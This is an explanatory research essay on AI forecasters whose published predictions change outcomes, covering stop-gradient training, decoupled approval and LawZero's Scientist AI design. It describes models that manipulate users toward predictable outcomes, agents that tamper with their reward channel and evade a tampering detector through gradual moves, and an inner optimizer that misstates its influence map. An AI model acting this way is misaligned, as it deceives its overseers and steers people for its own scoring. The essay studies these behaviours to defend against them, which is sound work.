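These markets can't distinguish the solver from the maximizer, because no price is much easier to predict than another. The second experiment does give agents one small incentive to steer the price. A one-point change in an agent's forecast moves the price used to score its previous forecast by about 0.16 points. By adjusting its new forecast to bring that price closer to the previous one, an agent could cut the combined squared error of the two forecasts by only about 2.5%.

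Hudson tested steering more directly, but with a small neural network instead of a language model. The network predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose among them based on its predictions. When the gradient passed through the user's choice during training, the network became more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate across all eight. It had learned to influence the user towards actions with predictable outcomes, and the user's benefit stopped growing. Removing that gradient reduced the manipulation the network had already learned. Like the population-based training experiments of Krueger and colleagues, this experiment shows what a training signal rewards, but it is poor evidence about the reasoning of a model that can work out how readers will react.

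### A small experiment that would tell the four models apart

No published test appears to have asked a single language model to forecast an event that has several self-consistent answers, some more predictable than others. The bank run would make a simple test. Researchers could show a model another newspaper's past forecasts and what followed them, so it could learn the influence map. They would then tell the model that the newspaper will print its answer, and ask for the risk of a run at two banks, one whose accounts imply a 30% risk without a forecast and one whose accounts imply 70%. Because the researchers would choose the influence map, they would need only the model's two forecasts, not real depositors.

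| Model | Forecast when the accounts imply 30% | Forecast when the accounts imply 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 30% | 70% |
| Solver | 10% | 90% |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100% |
| Chooser that prefers panic | 90% | 90% |
| Chooser that prefers calm | 10% | 10% |

The second bank is necessary because a solver and a chooser that prefers calm would both forecast 10% for the first. As a control, the researchers could ask the same questions but tell the models that the forecast will stay sealed until the outcome is known. All five models should then answer 30% and 70%. If a model doesn't, it may be too inaccurate for its main test results to be informative.

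If a model forecasts a 30% risk for the first bank, the researchers would need to ask it what the risk would be if the paper printed 30%. A correct answer of 24.6% would show that the model can predict how readers would react but didn't use that ability in its forecast. If it can't answer correctly, it might stop ignoring its own influence once it became more capable. To test whether the model can anticipate its own forecast, the researchers could adapt a task from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which asks a model to predict the probabilities it will give after reasoning step by step.

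*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that even a model that optimizes only the accuracy of its current prediction has an incentive to find a fixed point that is stable and likely. The researchers could test this by moving the upper fixed point from 90% to 98%. A solver that started from 30% would still print 10%, while a model that looked for the most predictable fixed point would print 98%.

Asking a model for the highest score would invite it to act as a maximizer, and asking for a figure that will still be accurate after publication would describe the solver's method to it. Asking only for the risk of a run avoids both problems. Developers train most chatbots on people's ratings as well as on prediction, so to get evidence about stop-gradient training, the researchers would need a model trained only to predict, with outcomes held fixed.

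Experimenters could also ask the model to explain its choice, but the figures it prints would be better evidence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues showing that models fine-tuned to take risks can describe that tendency when asked. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models report lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 0.15 on average. A maximizer that recognized the questions as a test could also print 10% and 90% in the test but still print 100% in the newspaper.

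## Training designs that rely on the cut

It is hard to find out how a trained model reaches its forecasts, so researchers who want an indifferent predictor have mostly worked on its training. Their designs apply the cut not only to the single gradient step but also to the ratings, the data and the choice of which forecast to publish.

### Two early designs

The backwards-facing oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2018, is a forecaster that learns from all its past outcomes. It finds the function from background facts to outcomes that best fits its past cases, then applies that function to the next case. It uses only outcomes that have already happened, so the next forecast's effect on its own outcome does not affect the fit. Treutlein and Hudson showed that such a forecaster can settle only at a fixed point, which is easiest to see when all its cases look alike. If its forecasts approach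 some figure p, new outcomes occur with a frequency close to f(p) and gradually outnumber the old ones. The best-fitting forecast then also approaches f(p), so p must equal f(p).

Irrelevant differences between cases can mislead such an oracle. Suppose the newspaper happened to print a 10% chance of a run for a few banks with even registration numbers and a 90% chance for a few similar banks with odd ones. The published forecasts would cause runs at roughly those rates, so the fitted function would treat the registration number as a cause of runs, and later outcomes would keep matching its predictions. To find the real cause, the oracle would need its own published forecasts among the background facts.

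Decoupled approval applies the cut in reinforcement learning. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn from a supervisor's ratings and can tamper with the channel that delivers them. Normally the agent is rated on the action it takes, so an action that inflates ratings also inflates its own rating. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, the supervisor rates the second, and training adjusts only the probability of the second.

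Suppose a robot is equally likely to work, which deserves a rating of 1, or to press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. The usual method gives work a rating of 1 and the button 10. Under decoupling, the robot presses the button half the time, regardless of which action the supervisor is rating. Work therefore gets 6 on average and the button gets 5, so training favours work.

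Uesato and colleagues proved that tampering has no effect on the average policy-gradient update if it adds the same amount to every rating. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't fit this assumption. For example, a hacked rating system might give high marks only to further hacking.

The method was tested in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push the blocks.

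| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with ratings of each action's overall merit. Agents trained on these ratings maximized only the next one, so they had no reason to set up later opportunities for tampering. Decoupling removed the remaining excess. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. A penalty from a trained tampering detector did not help ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

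Treutlein and Hudson suggest using the same method to apply a stop-gradient to a forecaster whose scores are not differentiable. The newspaper would draw two forecasts, print one and score the other against what happened. If both draws are close to 90%, the average update is about zero, because depositors never saw the scored forecast. Using REINFORCE on the printed forecast would instead push the forecasts towards 100%.

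### A predictor with a fixed dataset

The most detailed design of this kind is LawZero's Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues present as a list of requirements with partial proofs, not as a finished system. Its central part is the Predictor, a network Q that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true.

The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Before training, software marks each record either as an established fact, such as a measurement, or as a claim someone made. For example, "The bank is sound" becomes "the chairman said in March that the bank is sound", which is true even if the bank is failing. The Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why the chairman made it. This design is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the aims of the people who wrote its training text.

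The training target is the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior. The loss J is zero only if Q agrees with P_n on every question. J therefore measures distance from the posterior and leaves out how uncertain the events themselves are. In the quadratic score, this corresponds to keeping −(p − q)² and dropping −q(1 − q), the term through which a newspaper could profit from making runs more predictable.

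A further requirement forbids any training signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers, whether real, predicted or only desired. The requirement applies to the loss, the updates and the choice among saved versions, so it covers the outer-loop selection that a stop-gradient does not cover. Developers may compare versions only on the fixed data.

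Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning without the mathematics in *The Scientist AI*. A network with random weights has no coherent goals, and neither does the posterior it is trained to approximate, so the danger is that the network acquires goals during training.

### Forecasts as interventions

The Predictor still needs to know what its forecasts would do. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the published forecast as a variable that somebody sets from outside, and train the Predictor on questions such as

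Q(run | bank, do(print p)).

The notation do(…), from the theory of causal models, means setting a variable rather than observing it. A reader who sees the newspaper print 90% can infer both that the accounts look bad and that depositors will panic. If someone sets the figure to 90% regardless of the accounts, only the second inference holds. So the answer to the question is the Predictor's estimate of f(p).

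In Fornasiere and colleagues' informal version, the trainer tells the Predictor that it may well give another answer, and asks how likely the event would be if it were to output q. Training repeats this for many values of q. Because the question supplies q, the Predictor doesn't have to guess its own answer, so a rough self-model can't determine the forecast through that guess. The Predictor would still have to guess its answers to later questions.

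The design also forbids any learning signal from flowing back through the published forecast into Q. Bengio and colleagues offer one objective that would do this:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past covers the Predictor's explanations of the data, Q_future covers its predictions about later events, and sg is the stop-gradient. The first term fits the explanations to the data. The second fits the predictions to the explanations, which the stop-gradient holds constant.

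A small example shows what could go wrong without the cut. Suppose depositors panicked in 40% of past cases, and let a be the Predictor's estimate of that rate, with a past loss of (a − 0.4)². Suppose the future loss scores a forecast b against panics that the Predictor simulates with probability a. The expected squared error is

(b − a)² + a(1 − a).

With the cut, a settles at 40% and b follows it. Without the cut, training can also lower the loss by making the simulated future more certain, and a falls to zero. If the past loss counts ten times as much, still without the cut, a settles at 38.9% instead of 40%. The same distortion occurred in the A-split example, where a learner without the cut changed its later values to make them easier to predict.

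The objective satisfies the requirement that training use no signals from a prediction's consequences, but its inventors have not worked out whether it also meets their stricter mathematical definition of indifference.

The hardest practical problem is learning f from records. If a rival paper printed a 90% chance of a run for every bank with weak accounts, and 90% of those banks had runs, we can't tell from the archive how many runs the forecasts caused. Bengio's team suggests building toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such hypothetical answers an open problem.

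### Choosing what to publish

A published forecast should remain the Predictor's forecast after allowing for its publication:

p = Q(run | bank, do(print p)).

This is the fixed-point condition, with the Predictor's estimate in place of f. The Predictor gives one answer for each p, so it doesn't have to choose among the solutions. The Scaffold, the program that surrounds the Predictor and decides what to release, makes that choice. Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as how closely a forecast satisfies the condition or how likely the forecast is to cause harm.

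The Scaffold also includes a guardrail, which asks the Predictor how likely a designated harm is if the forecast is released and how likely it is if nothing is released. If releasing the forecast raises the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, the system gives no answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the guardrail puts the risk of harm from releasing that figure at 30%, so the user gets no prediction.

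Suppose the designated harm is a bank run, the risk without a forecast is 30%, and the threshold is a log-odds increase of 1. Printing 60% would raise the log-odds by 1.25 and printing 90% would raise them by 3.04, so the newspaper could print only 10%. The whole system would behave like the chooser that prefers calm, except that somebody wrote this preference down, so an auditor can read it and object.

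A rule for choosing forecasts can affect outcomes even if it doesn't refer to them. If no fixed point exists, the Scaffold can publish the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the condition. In the Covid example, a forecast of 50% lets the wave happen and is wrong by 50 points, while 51% prevents the wave and is wrong by 51 points. The Scaffold would therefore publish 50%, and the wave would happen. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest breaking ties in favour of the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the one nearest to 50%, the newspaper would print 60%, and six banks in ten would suffer runs instead of one in ten.

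Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to leaving any choice open, because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule settles it. He also rejects the older approach of forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast, because reading the forecast makes its premise false. For the bank, that approach gives the same inaccurate forecast as the blind model.

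Heitzig's alternative is to publish a set of probabilities. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it. The set is self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers do this. He proves that a smallest self-consistent set always exists, so the system doesn't have to choose which set to publish. If the set must be a range, then under certain conditions on how readers react, it runs from the risk without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach starting from that risk. The newspaper would print "10% to 30%" for this bank and "70% to 90%" for one whose risk without a forecast is 70%.

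The range for the first bank doesn't show depositors that a forecast of 90% would also have come true. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every self-consistent figure, here 10% to 90%, but a range that wide would be of little use to depositors. Someone still has to choose between the two versions, but they can do so once, in advance, for all questions.

### Shuffling futures

The ban on signals from consequences is a rule about training code. Bengio and colleagues propose a mathematical counterpart, consequence-invariance, which requires answers to stay the same when equally likely futures are swapped.

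Let σ be a rule that rearranges possible worlds, sending each world to exactly one other or to itself. It must leave the past of every world unchanged, and it must preserve the prior probability of every event. If y is an event, σy is the event made up of the rearranged worlds. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every pair of questions the Predictor can answer.

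The Bayesian posterior passes this test:

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy, σx, D_n) / P_0(σx, D_n) = P_0(y, x, D_n) / P_0(x, D_n) = P_n(y | x).

The middle step holds because σ leaves D_n unchanged and preserves the prior. An objective that favors particular outcomes is not invariant in this way. Suppose it scores one of two equally accurate Predictors higher because that one makes song A a hit instead of song B. Swapping the two songs must reverse the ranking, but an invariant objective assigns the same values before and after the swap.

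This gives limited protection in the bank example. A run and the bank's survival are not equally likely, so no shuffle simply swaps them. Finer shuffles swap the chance events behind each outcome, but they constrain the Predictor only if someone can express the resulting events as questions.

The paper's example is a random walk in which a marker on a line moves one step up or down at each tick. If the published probability of a step up is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Lower forecasts make the true probability 1/4, and higher ones make it 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore a fixed point.

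A forecaster could use this freedom to move the marker to any position while keeping every forecast exactly right. To bring it to position 10, it would print 75% when the marker is below 10, 25% when it is above 10 and 50% when it is at 10. Starting from zero, the marker would reach 10 after 20 steps on average and then spend about 93% of its time within two steps of it.

Consequence-invariance rules this out. One allowed shuffle reflects the line about zero by flipping all future chance events and all published forecasts. An invariant Predictor must then satisfy

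Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z),

where z is the marker's position. At zero the forecast has to be 50%, and a push upwards at +5 requires an equal push downwards at −5. The strategy for reaching 10 breaks both conditions.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits. The reflection leaves zero where it is, so an invariant Predictor may still hold the marker there. The protection depends on how many shuffles turn a target into distinct alternatives that the Predictor can be asked about, which they do not analyse. The formula also permits a forecaster that pushes the marker towards 10 from any positive position and towards −10 from any negative one. That forecaster favours neither target over the other, but it favours both over all other positions. The reflection depends on a prior that treats all possible forecasts as equally likely.

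Even with a perfect Predictor, the Scaffold would determine the marker's drift, because the Predictor's answer for any q in the range is q. If the designated harm is reaching −10, a Scaffold that minimizes harm would always print 75%, and the marker would climb by an average of half a step per tick. A Scaffold that commits to as little as possible would always print 50%, and the marker would wander. The second rule seems better here, although in the bank example it led to the forecast of 60%.

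### The safety bound

Training might produce a dangerous Predictor before it gets close to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a designated harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They sort Predictors into narrow bands by loss and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random.
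- C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band.

Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof adds up the probability of a dangerous Predictor across the bands. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training raises that fraction at most a thousandfold, the total probability is at most one in a million. The hard part is showing that the fraction and the increase are both small.

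The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements about each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But errors in a neural network are rarely independent. One learned habit, such as underrating slow influence, could produce all 10,000, and the fraction might then be near 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and its authors acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes. Nobody can compute R_shell directly. Researchers could disprove a low estimate by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the estimate correct. Random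 networks almost never forecast well, so the low-loss bands, where trained networks end up, are the hardest to sample.

The argument for a small C_bad is that the cut leaves no training signal pointing towards harm. Training could therefore concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something else training responds to, such as gradient size. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the theorem.

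A second, simpler result doesn't use either number. If training brings the Predictor close enough to the posterior, the system is as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. The result requires the posterior to be safe in that role over a whole deployment, in which many individually acceptable answers could add up to harm. Neither result covers misuse, honest mistakes caused by lack of data, or interactions between several Predictors.

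The reply to the objection about inner optimizers uses the same bound. At zero loss the Predictor equals the posterior, so nothing else determines its predictions. Before training reaches zero loss, an inner optimizer could do harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, and the reply relies on the assumption that such patterns are rare at every level of loss.

The design makes an inner optimizer's task harder. The earlier maximizer could print 100% itself, but here the question supplies the forecast and the Scaffold chooses which one to print. To cause a panic, the optimizer would have to misstate the influence map, for example by answering that a forecast of 10% would leave the risk at 40%. The Scaffold would then find no fixed point at 10%. But if 10% is never printed, there is no outcome to check this false answer against, so training can penalize it only for conflicting with the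 Predictor's other answers.

Another objection is that a model may contain information that its answers don't reveal, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The design's Explainer proposes statements in ordinary language that might account for an answer. The Predictor assigns them probabilities, which feed into the answer, so a false explanation should cause detectable inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because the network could encode information that no sentence in its language expresses.

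They also consider the objection that a competitive system has to act, for example by running experiments. They would put such actions in the Scaffold and give the Predictor only the results. The whole system could then be an agent, and the theorem would cover only one of its parts. LawZero adds that the Predictor could forecast whether an action violates a moral principle but would have no preference for upholding it, so people would have to specify every harm the guardrail checks for.

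### When later datasets contain earlier forecasts

The observed consequences of one Predictor's forecasts can enter the dataset for a later run. The later run's Predictor starts from random weights, so the data are the only link between the two Predictors.

This link is useful if the records include the published forecasts. For example, a record that the newspaper printed 90% and a run followed is evidence about f(90%). But the records give evidence only about the figures that the Scaffold chose, so a newspaper that always prints 10% will learn a great deal about f(10%) and nothing about f(60%). Heitzig lists how to estimate responses to unpublished reports as an open question.

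If the records omit the forecasts, the forecasts' effects look like part of the banks' own risk. Suppose certain banks have a 70% risk without a forecast, and an early system without a guardrail forecast 90% for them. The next dataset shows that 90% of these banks suffered runs, so the new Predictor learns 90% as their natural risk. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 should block the 90% forecast, because it raises the log-odds by 1.35 over the true baseline. But the increase over the mistaken baseline is zero, so the guardrail lets the forecast through.

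Complete records don't preserve neutrality across runs either, because shuffles leave the past unchanged and each new dataset includes events that were still in the future during earlier runs. Suppose two singers have equal prospects, and the Scaffold breaks the tie at random in favour of the first, whose song becomes a hit. The next Predictor is trained on data that includes the hit, so it correctly expects the first singer to do better. Each run is neutral given its data, but the sequence behaves like Pólya's urn, in which early luck has lasting effects. If the Scaffold broke ties alphabetically, the advantage would build up for the singer whose name came first, although no Predictor preferred either singer.

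Bengio and colleagues argue that the current training run gives a Predictor no reward for manipulating future data. This is true of each run, but if developers judged successive systems by their accuracy in deployment, they would again be selecting for systems that influence outcomes.

The protection also depends on how long a run lasts. The formal model excludes any world in which a Predictor's published forecasts cause records in its own dataset, but it allows them to cause records in the next Predictor's dataset. A newspaper could therefore train a new Predictor every night on the previous day's news without breaking this rule. If its records left out the forecasts, the newspaper would be retraining every day on the effects of its own forecasts.
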